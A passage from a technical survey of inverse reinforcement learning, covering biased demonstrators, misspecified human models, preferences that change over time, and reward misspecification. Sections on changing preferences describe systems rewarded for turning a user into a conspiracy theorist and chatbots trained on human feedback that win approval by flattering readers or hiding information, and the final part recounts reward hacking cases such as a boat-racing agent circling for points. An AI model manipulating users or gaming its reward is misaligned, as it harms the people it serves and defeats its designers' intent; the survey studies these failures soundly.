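| How she chooses | Her reward | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for the highest total | 1 at L, 2 at R | Leaves through R |
| Goes right whatever she wants | 0 everywhere | Anything |
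| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move right | Walks back and forth for ever |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move right | Leaves through L |
| Plans for the lowest total | −1 at L, −2 at R | Never leaves |

All five predict her behaviour in this corridor equally well. Watching her in other environments rules out some planners, but not the approach in general, since somebody can always define a planner that also produces her behaviour there.

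The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, written $K$. Take a program that produces the true planner and reward. A few more lines can run the planner on the reward, which gives $\pi$, and then wrap the result as a habit $p_{\pi}$ that ignores rewards. So

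$$K(p_{\pi},0)\le K(p,R)+c$$

where $c$ is the length of those extra lines. The habit explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the true one. The same argument covers the third and fourth rows of the table. The last row needs only two minus signs, one that reverses the reward and one that makes the planner reverse it back.

The inequality gives the true explanation no clear advantage, which is enough to leave an agent unable to identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to record the strength of every bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. Somebody could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest, but choosing that language would require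 already knowing the answer.

The same problem appears in the Boltzmann model. If $\beta$ is −1, the demonstrator prefers worse actions. One step right from cell 2 then lowers the probability of task B from 0.5 to 0.38, whereas the same step raised it to 0.64 with $\beta=1$. An observer who considers the two values of $\beta$ equally likely learns nothing about the task from the step, because their effects cancel exactly.

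### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One example might be that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want.

Knowing the reward in some tasks can also help. Suppose the observer knows that the demonstrator faces task A on ten days, and sees her go left from cell 2 on eight of them. The probability that $\beta$ is 1 rather than −1 rises from 0.5 to 0.98. If she then steps right from cell 2 when the observer doesn't know the task, the probability of task B rises to 0.63, almost as high as if the observer had known $\beta$. This still assumes that she chooses in the same way in both tasks.

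A third possibility is to look at how a person reaches her decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites in this game. But if we could see that her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money. With a human Alice, we would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour.

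### Learning false beliefs

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) tests a method for learning from people who plan well but with a wrong world model. The method takes tasks whose rewards are known and looks for the transitions under which a person's actions would have been nearly optimal. It then uses those transitions in place of the real ones to infer her reward in new tasks. A single task with a known reward isn't enough, because the belief that every button leads straight to the goal would explain any button she pressed.

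They first tried the method on simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid, where any of the 49 cells could be the target. The users had the four direction buttons mixed up, so someone who wanted to go left might press the button for down. Standard IRL could not recover the rewards because it assumes that the user knows what the buttons do. IRL that used the learned beliefs recovered the rewards accurately. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. Reddy and colleagues report in the appendix that the beliefs were also much harder to learn when the buttons were mixed up differently in different parts of the grid.

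Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. Their actions made more sense if they believed that the game ran more slowly than it did. At each step, a program used this inferred belief to work out where the player expected an action to lead, and chose the action that would really lead there. With this help, players landed between the flags significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

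The study is good evidence that real people's errors can have a structure worth learning, but weaker evidence that the method found the players' actual beliefs, which nobody could check directly. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, so some of the improvement may have come from the slower game. The researchers knew the rewards in this part of the study, so it did not test whether the learned beliefs help to infer what a person wants.

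### Learning an unknown bias

False beliefs are only one kind of error. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn how a demonstrator plans without specifying her errors in advance. They trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's policy from a map and a reward. They could then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the predicted policy matched her behaviour.

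The method has two versions, and both assume the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. The first learns the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then infers the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. The second has no known rewards. It assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal, so it starts with a network trained on a simulated optimal agent and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

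The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids. One was optimal, and five each had a different bias: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon, and too much or too little confidence that a move would work. The other six were the same but with Boltzmann noise added. The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward.

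| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational one | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learn both from scratch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assume near-optimality, with an exact planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

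Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average. Learning everything from scratch failed almost completely, inferring a useless reward. Yet when the researchers moved the walls, this version correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. This is the danger that Steinhardt and Evans describe, and it means a designer can't judge an inferred reward by how well it predicts behaviour.

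Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, because with an optimal demonstrator an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum and the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. Their full results support this for demonstrators without noise, but the exact planner did far worse on most of the noisy ones. With plain Boltzmann noise it earned 8.7%, compared with 91.4% for the learned planner. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have beaten both, but they didn't include one.

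The scores may also understate the harm that biases cause. An agent in these grids can do well by finding the best square and staying there, and a biased demonstrator often reaches that square eventually. Real people might have different biases in different tasks or lose them with practice, and neither method allows for a demonstrator who is still learning.

### How much error a model can tolerate

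No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider an observer who assumes one rule linking rewards to policies while the demonstrator follows another. They ask when the inferred reward still has the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

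They find that the assumption of optimality is very sensitive to error, while the Boltzmann model tolerates at least a moderate amount. A third standard model, in which the demonstrator accounts for her own future randomness when she values her actions, lies in between. The corridor example suggests why. The woman leaves through L on seven days out of ten. An observer who assumes she is optimal concludes that she values the two exits equally, because she uses both. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model concludes that she prefers L. If her three walks to R were mistakes, this is correct even if they don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

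The observer can still badly misjudge the size of the difference in value. With $\beta=1$, it infers that the difference between two actions is the logarithm of how many times more often the demonstrator takes one than the other. Suppose a driver would lose 20 units of value by swerving off the road. A Boltzmann-rational driver would swerve about twice in a billion chances. If his hand slips once in a thousand, the observer infers a difference of only 6.9. It still correctly infers that he prefers to stay on the road, but an agent using this estimate to weigh a crash against a delay would greatly underestimate how bad the crash is.

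Skalse and Abate also find that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong transitions. The discount factor is the greater worry because researchers often choose it fairly arbitrarily. Suppose a woman in cell 1 walks to R when the corridor has 21 cells but leaves through L when it has 22. If her discount factor is 0.9, L is worth 11–12% as much to her as R. An observer who assumes 0.95 would conclude that L is worth 34–36% as much as R. An agent that used this estimate with the correct discount factor would leave through L in corridors of 12 to 21 cells, even though she would walk to R.

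These results assume unlimited data and treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, so they don't measure how much an agent loses when the model is slightly wrong. In their longer 2024 study, Skalse and Abate therefore measure such errors with the same distance between rewards that they use to study ambiguity. They criticise Hong and colleagues (2023) for comparing the numbers in two reward functions directly, because similar numbers can lead to very different behaviour, and very different numbers to similar behaviour. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that errors about a person's available options can be catastrophic.

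### When a bias helps

A known bias can make behaviour more informative. Suppose R gives a reward of 2, and L gives either 1 or −1. A perfect planner goes right from every cell either way, so watching her reveals nothing about L. But someone who looks only two moves ahead can't see R from cell 1. She leaves through L if its reward is 1 and goes right if it is −1, so an observer who knows how far ahead she looks can learn L's reward from that one move.

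Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. They used 20 random environments, each with ten states and 64 possible rewards, and gave the observer the correct model of the demonstrator. With enough data, all of the biases except a model based on loss aversion could be more informative than perfect rationality. However, this result takes each bias at its most helpful strength, and many other strengths made the inference worse.

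They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. They measured the observer's log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward. Giving all four rewards equal probability results in a log loss of 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Return from the inferred reward, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|
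| 3 | 0.690 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.856 |

Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so the observer learned almost nothing about that reward. Those who looked three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference. The last column, which comes from a different inference method, shows a smaller benefit. The driver with the most informative behaviour didn't produce the best return.

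The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. In task B, a demonstrator in cell 1 who looks two moves ahead leaves through L. An observer who assumes full foresight and $\beta=5$ becomes 96% confident that the task is A. The demonstrator would have done the same in task A, so a correct model would have left the probability at 0.5. Averaged over the two tasks, the wrong model has a log loss of 1.60, while ignoring the demonstrator's behaviour gives 0.69. Chan and colleagues found that in their random environments too, treating a biased demonstrator as merely noisy was sometimes worse than making no inference.

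The model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. It even helped to model the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor in place of a fixed planning horizon. Chan and colleagues also suggest asking people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that the observer knows which bias to expect, though they haven't tried this with real people.

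## Handling a person whose preferences change

The methods described so far assume that the reward stays the same while the observer watches. If the demonstrator's reward changes halfway through, combining all the evidence can produce a reward she never had. An agent that works for someone over a long period has to notice such a change. It also has to decide whether to serve her earlier preferences or her current ones, which better statistics can't settle.

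### Ten days in the corridor

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta=1$ starts in cell 2 every day, and the observer records only her first step. She goes left on the first five days and right on the next five. Here are four explanations.

| Explanation | Chance of left, days 1–5 | Chance of right, days 6–10 | Probability of all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, then task B from day 6 | 0.665 | 0.585 | 0.0089 |
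| Task A throughout | 0.665 | 0.335 | 0.00055 |
| Task B throughout | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.00084 |
| Both exits worth 2 to her | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00098 |

The observed steps are about 16 times as likely under a switch from task A to task B as under a constant task A, 10 times as likely as under a constant task B, and 9 times as likely as under indifference. These figures overstate the evidence for a switch, because we picked day 6 after seeing the data. If we instead assume the switch was equally likely on any day from the second to the tenth, the ratios fall to about 6.5, 4.2 and 3.6.

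The conclusion also depends on the observer's prior probability of a switch. The next table shows the observer's confidence in a switch after the ten days for different priors, with the remaining prior probability split equally among the other three explanations.

| Prior chance of a switch | Confidence if it could only come on day 6 | Confidence if it could come on any day |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79% | 60% |
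| 10% | 55% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 4% |

An agent may have to act on a possible switch long before it is confident that one has happened. If the observer rules out a switch, the average reward at L is about 2.1, so an agent acting for her from cell 2 should go left. If the observer gives a switch on an unknown day a prior chance of more than about 2.3%, the agent should go right, even though it is then only about 10% confident in the switch. The threshold is this low because the explanations in which her preferences stay constant, taken together, give going left only a slight advantage.

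### Why a changing reward is more ambiguous

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study a demonstrator whose reward can be different at every step of an episode. With the usual model of a person who values some randomness in her choices, the rewards that fit her policy are

$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a|s)+\nu_t(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\nu_{t+1}(s')$$

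where $\nu_t$ can be any function of the state, except that it must be zero once the episode is over. This is the static formula with a time index on every term. A static reward left one number free per state, and a changing reward leaves one free per state at every step. In a ten-step episode in the corridor, that makes 30 free numbers instead of three.

So even someone whose behaviour never changes could have a reward that changes constantly. Behaviour can also change while the reward stays fixed. In task B, a person in cell 1 with three moves left should head for R, but with two moves left she can no longer reach it and should leave through L. An observer who didn't know about the deadline might conclude that she had come to prefer L.

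Economists use a theorem by Sydney Afriat to test whether any fixed preferences could explain a series of purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents this test as a form of IRL. Suppose coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2 on Monday, and a woman spends 4 on two teas. She could have bought two coffees for 2, so she must prefer two teas. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends 4 on two coffees when two teas would have cost 2. No fixed preferences can explain both days, provided she always likes having more of either drink.

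The test checks for longer cycles of the same kind, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of purchases. Failing it is a sign that the person's preferences changed, although a single careless purchase can also cause a failure. Passing it is weaker evidence that they stayed the same, because preferences can change without leading to contradictory purchases.

### Assuming that changes are rare

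To choose among the many rewards that fit, the observer has to assume something about how rewards change. One natural assumption is that they rarely change. Shehab and colleagues look for the sequence of rewards that explains the policy with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending the final interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy within it. When that becomes impossible, it marks a switch and starts a new interval. It finds each switch by bisection, so it doesn't have to test every step.

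This greedy approach finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time. It works because the reward chosen for a later interval never forces an extra switch earlier on, since potential shaping can absorb the difference. (The printed proof of this step alters the reward at only one time step, which would itself be a switch, but applying the same shaping at every step repairs it.)

The researchers tested the algorithm on a five-by-five grid with episodes of 50 steps and five switches at random times. They scored how well the inferred intervals matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random guesses average 0.

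| Recorded episodes | Match with true intervals | Switches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy known | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.88 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

With less data, the algorithm returns a simpler explanation, and it never found more reward switches than there were. But someone who gave one demonstration a day would need about 22,000 years to supply eight million. The reward would also have to switch at the same moments in every episode. That might be roughly true of an animal that gets thirsty partway through each session, but a person who gives up meat does it once, so nobody can record that switch repeatedly.

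Shehab and colleagues also try a different assumption, that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features. A table of these rewards, with one column per step, therefore has low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the table's singular values, a standard substitute. In their simulation, the agent's reward depended on two places, home and water, with weights that drifted over time. The method recovered both features, although they were not specified in advance.

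They then used the inferred rewards to plan in two altered grids. The table gives the log-likelihood of the true agent's behaviour under each policy, and values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Grid with added walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Planned with the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copied from the original grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
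| Planned with dynamic IRL's reward | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Planned with a single fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

Dynamic IRL (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) assumes that the weights follow a random walk. The low-rank reward came close to the true one in both grids. The fixed reward did worse than copying the old policy each time, so inferring one static reward can be worse than inferring none when the demonstrator's reward changes. However, all these rewards were inferred from the exact policy, and a real observer would have only recordings.

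### Letting old evidence fade

An observer can also follow a changing reward without deciding when it changed, by giving recent behaviour more weight. The simplest way is to update an estimate $x$ with each new observation $o$ using a constant step size $\mu$:

$$x\leftarrow x+\mu(o-x)$$

An observation made $k$ steps ago then has weight $\mu(1-\mu)^k$. If the step size shrank as $1/n$ instead, every observation would count equally and $x$ would be an ordinary average.

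Let $x$ be the estimated chance that the woman in the corridor goes right, starting at 0.5. With $\mu=0.3$, it falls to 0.08 after the five days she steps left and climbs to 0.85 after the five days she steps right, while the ordinary average returns to 0.5. The drawback is that if she chose at random every day, the estimate would keep fluctuating with a typical error of about 0.21, however long the observer watched. With $\mu=0.1$, that error falls to about 0.11, but the estimate reaches only 0.58 after the ten days.

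*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) builds this idea into an IRL algorithm that infers the reward of other machines as they learn. The machines adjust their parameters $\theta$ in small steps in the direction that increases their reward $R(\theta)$. The IRL algorithm estimates each direction from the difference between successive values of $\theta$. It then moves its own point in those directions, giving more weight to steps taken near that point, and adds random noise. In the long run, the point visits each location with a frequency proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $\beta$ here is a ratio of step sizes. The logarithm of those frequencies therefore gives the reward, up to scale and an added constant.

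Because the step size is constant, the algorithm can keep following a reward that jumps from time to time. Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse rewards that jump more slowly than the algorithm adapts, at about the same rate, and faster. Their results apply in the limit of very small steps and require the observer to see the learners' parameters, which is possible with some machines but not with people.

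### Separate rewards for separate stretches

The problem gets much easier if the observer knows when the reward changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) returns to Ng and Russell's linear programme, which requires the demonstrator to be optimal everywhere. Someone who pursues conflicting goals one after another can't meet that requirement under any single reward, except a trivial one such as zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore cut the recording into segments and fit a reward to each, requiring the demonstrator's actions to be optimal only in the states visited during that segment.

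They tested the method on a "greedy snake" that chases a reward around a 48-by-48 grid. Whenever the snake collects the reward, a new one appears elsewhere. The recording contained 2,022 actions and 48 changes of the reward's location. The method located the reward correctly in every segment, predicted 94% of the snake's actions, and took less than half a second in total.

The test is easier than it sounds, because the researchers told the method when the changes happen. Each segment ends when the snake reaches its reward, so an observer could presumably do as well by guessing that the goal is wherever the segment ends. The researchers suggest using a separate method to detect when the changes happen, such as change-point detection or a model with hidden states.

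*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), from the same group, treats an animal's intentions as hidden states, each with its own reward function, and assumes that the animal switches between them with fixed probabilities. The method infers the rewards and the switching probabilities together. In labyrinth recordings of mice with free access to water, it found two intentions, which the researchers called "exploring" and "tired". The "tired" reward led a mouse back to the entrance. An exploring mouse was more likely to become tired at the next step than to keep exploring, and once tired it usually stayed that way until the end of the trial.

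This model predicted behaviour better than dynamic IRL did, both for these mice and for a second group. The names are still an interpretation, because a mouse that always valued both novelty and home might also explore first and return later, once there was little left to see.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models the reward as $r(s,a,t)=\phi(s,a)\cdot w(t)$, where the features $\phi$ are fixed and the weights $w$ vary over time. It covers mice in a maze and mice moving freely, but the researchers checked the inferred rewards only where the states can be listed, because recovering the reward requires values that are impractical to compute otherwise.

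### When she is only learning

A person's behaviour can also change because she learns something. Suppose the woman in the corridor faces task B on all ten days but believes until the end of day 5 that exit R gives nothing. With $\beta=1$, she goes left from cell 2 with probability 0.54 while she believes this and right with probability 0.58 afterwards. Her ten steps are about 3.8 times as likely under this explanation as under task B with correct beliefs throughout. They are 2.8 times as likely again if her reward switched on day 6, but learning is still the more probable explanation if the observer thought beforehand that it was more than 2.8 times as likely as a switch.

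On both accounts, the agent should now take her to R. But the switch implies L was once worth 4 to her, while the discovery implies it was only ever worth 1. If she later forgot about R or somebody locked it, the two accounts would differ on how much she would mind.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who learn from the rewards they receive. The observer used a version of Bayesian IRL with a simulated learner for each candidate reward function. After each recorded episode, the observer updates each learner with the rewards its candidate function would have given, then checks how well that learner predicts the next episode.

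In one experiment, demonstrators moved around a slippery five-by-five grid and the observer considered 25 possible rewards. When the observer wrongly assumed that a learning demonstrator had a fixed policy, it assigned the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 episodes. It did about as badly when it assumed that a fixed demonstrator was learning. The early episodes were the most misleading, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them.

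The observer didn't need to know exactly how the demonstrator learned. One setting, $\lambda$, controlled how much she relied on the rewards that actually followed an action rather than on her existing estimates. When the true value of $\lambda$ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% whenever it assumed a value from 0 to 0.8.

Learners can even reveal preferences that experts can't. If two buttons each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability, an expert who knows this reveals nothing about which fruit she prefers by choosing one. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. Giles and Chan also built a task with four rewards that differed only by potential shaping. Watching a demonstrator with a fixed policy gave the observer no information about which reward was correct, but with $\beta=5$, watching a learner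 made the observer almost certain.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer the reward from how a learner's policy changes. They assume that it learns by a standard rule. When action $a$ takes it from state $s$ to state $s'$ at step $t$, a learner with learning rate $\alpha$ changes its parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\gamma^{t}\,R(s')\,\nabla_{\theta}\ln\pi_{\theta}(a|s)$$

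If the observer knew the learner's parameters $\theta$ before and after an update, it could solve for the reward $R$. But it sees only the learner's states and actions, so it groups consecutive episodes into bundles, trains a copy of the policy on each bundle, and fits a reward to the differences between successive copies. Larger bundles give each copy more data but mix episodes from increasingly different policies, so choosing the bundle size involves the same compromise as choosing the constant step size.

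In a seven-by-seven grid, with bundles of 15 episodes, a new agent trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8, compared with 57.5 for the original learner. The first 750 of the 5,000 episodes were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. But the observer has to know the learning rule and the learning rate. When the copies used a network with twice as many hidden units as the learner's, the new agent earned only 46.9. Neither study used human demonstrators, and people surely learn in messier ways than these programs.

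### Deciding which preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a hard problem remains even if the observer knows exactly what a person wants at every moment and how each action would change those wants. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can fully understand both requests and still not know which to follow.

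They describe such cases with a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set $\Theta$ of the person's possible "cognitive states", which cover her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences;
- a set of actions $A$ for the AI system;
- transition probabilities $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}|s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$, which describe how each action affects both the world and the person;
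- a reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$.

An ordinary MDP could include $\theta$ in its state, but that wouldn't settle which reward function to use to evaluate a given step. If some policy is optimal under every $\theta$ the person could reach, the choice of reward function doesn't matter. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to make a moral choice.

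### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist if it shows them and returns to his natural state if it stops. He gives each showing a reward of −100 in his natural state and 100 as a conspiracy theorist. Let doing nothing be worth 0.

Real-time reward scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories earns $-100$ the first time, because he is still in his natural state, and 100 each time after that. Over $H$ steps, always showing him the theories earns $100(H-2)$, which is 0 for two steps, 100 for three and 800 for ten. When $H$ is greater than two, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive for influence, which exists when every optimal policy changes the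 course of the person's preferences compared with doing nothing. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to using real-time reward, because they count clicks when people make them.

Under initial reward, the system judges every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts in his natural state, each showing always counts as −100, and the system leaves him alone. But if he already believes the theories when the system learns his reward, each showing counts as 100, and the system keeps showing them. It would convert him again even if he recovered by chance and no longer wanted to see them, a problem called reward lock-in. Relearning his reward at regular intervals may not free him, because a Bob who still believes the theories will ask for more of them.

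Maximising a person's initial reward can also push them away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial reward encourages him to write, and keeps doing so even once he gives each step a reward of −10.

Adding up real-time reward also means comparing numbers from two different reward functions. Suppose a robot in cell 2 acts for a woman with the preferences of task B, and can spend one step persuading her to adopt those of task A. If it goes straight to R, it earns 1.8. If it persuades her first and then leaves through L, it earns 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. But perfect demonstrations don't reveal the scale of a reward, so task A's rewards could equally be a tenth as large, in which case persuasion would earn only 0.324. Even with excellent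 data on her behaviour, the designer might not know whether the objective favours persuading her.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Some researchers have suggested making systems short-sighted, so that they can't benefit from changing people. This works for Bob, since showing him the theories doesn't increase the system's reward within two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove that the danger grows with the horizon in a simple class of problems where the person can change only once. If the system could earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change.

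A longer horizon can also reduce the incentive to influence users, as with clickbait. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A designer therefore can't remove every incentive for influence by changing the horizon, and has to consider how soon each kind of influence benefits the system and when its drawbacks appear.

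### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could maximise when preferences change.

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | Main flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her preferences at each step | Often rewards changing her |
| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | Ignores any objection she had before she changed |
| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | Lock-in, and sometimes influence away from those preferences |
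| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had at each step without the system | Can't help her improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences at each step, with a ban on altering their natural course | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | By her present preferences, one step ahead | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
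| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose them, and serving them can still change her |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences she could come to have | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Final reward has some appeal, because people can often judge an experience more accurately once it is over. But it would favour converting Bob even if the system could take only one step, because Bob would judge the result after he had come to believe the theories. The usual way of training chatbots from human feedback resembles this objective, because people compare answers after reading them. A model can then earn more reward by persuading readers that its answer is good, for instance by flattering them or hiding information.

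ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability). A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if every reward function the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_{\theta}(\pi)\ge EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

The system must choose a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one $\theta$ without making it worse for another. A tutor could pass this test by teaching something the student would value both before and after learning it. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies.

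Even where the rule permits action, it may not determine which action to take. If the robot in cell 2 does nothing, the woman gets 0. Leaving through L is worth 3.6 under the preferences of task A and 0.9 under those of task B, while leaving through R is worth 1.8 under both. Both exits are better than staying under either set of preferences, so the rule requires the robot to leave the corridor. It doesn't determine which exit the robot should use, because neither is better than the other under both sets.

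### Objections and evidence

Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics of Bob's case doesn't determine whether his new preferences should count. Someone might discount them because the system created them by manipulation, but that judgement comes from the story. With the same states, actions and numbers, the influence can seem desirable if, for example, Bob is a patient who dislikes the first sessions of a therapy and later values it. An algorithm can't recover the distinction between manipulation and help from the rewards and transitions alone, so the designer has to supply it.

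The examples are also very simple, and their results depend on the chosen numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. The definitions of natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD also all use "doing nothing", which may be hard to define for a system that people already use every day.

Carroll and colleagues cite evidence of undesirable influence in deployed systems from 2023 work on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear, and 2021 work on clickbait. Both fit their analysis, but neither is enough to show that a system changed what people wanted. A flattering answer can win approval from someone whose preferences haven't changed, and a person can click on a headline and regret it.

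To measure a change in preferences, researchers would need to know how the same people would have developed without the system. They could estimate this by randomly giving some users access later than others. They would still have to separate new preferences from new knowledge. Giles and Chan point out that a listener may not know how much she enjoys a kind of music until she has tried it. If a recommender introduces her to jazz and she asks for more, it may have changed her taste or only helped her discover it.

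Alice's first request also shows a limitation of the model. She expected to want fast food and asked the assistant not to give in, so her request was about her own future preferences. The reward functions in a DR-MDP score what happens at each step but can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending them to score such changes. An assistant could then record that Alice wanted to resist a craving but would have been happy to change her mind on her doctor's advice.

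## Using an inferred reward where mistakes are costly

The methods an agent uses to compute new behaviour work just as well for a wrong reward as for a right one, so when the inferred reward is wrong, a better planner can make the outcome worse.

Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every move into cell 3 to encourage an agent in task B to leave the corridor through R. The agent starts in cell 2. If it looks one or two moves ahead, it goes to cell 3 and leaves through R. If it looks three moves ahead, it still goes to cell 3, but from there leaving at once is worth 2, while stepping back, returning for another bonus and then leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.07. The agent therefore steps back. The values are the same every time it returns to cell 3, so it never leaves.

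Researchers call a reward misspecified when it differs from what its designer wants, as it does here. They call it reward hacking when an agent earns a lot of reward in a way nobody intended. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a real case, in which an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

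Chess mostly avoids this problem because its rules define success completely. A short program can determine the winner from the final position, and nothing off the board matters. Most human tasks have no such definition. A reward for driving, for example, has to balance many factors, and Abbeel and Ng doubted they could weigh them. Leaving a factor out is also a choice about its weight, because it sets that weight to zero.

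In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. They point out that judging whether an agent has completed any non-trivial real-world task requires a complicated mechanism, which the agent may be able to influence. Inferring the reward from behaviour spares the designer from writing it down, but the inferred reward can still be wrong if the behaviour was ambiguous or the demonstrator made mistakes. So an agent needs some protection against errors in its reward.

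### Treating a written reward as evidence

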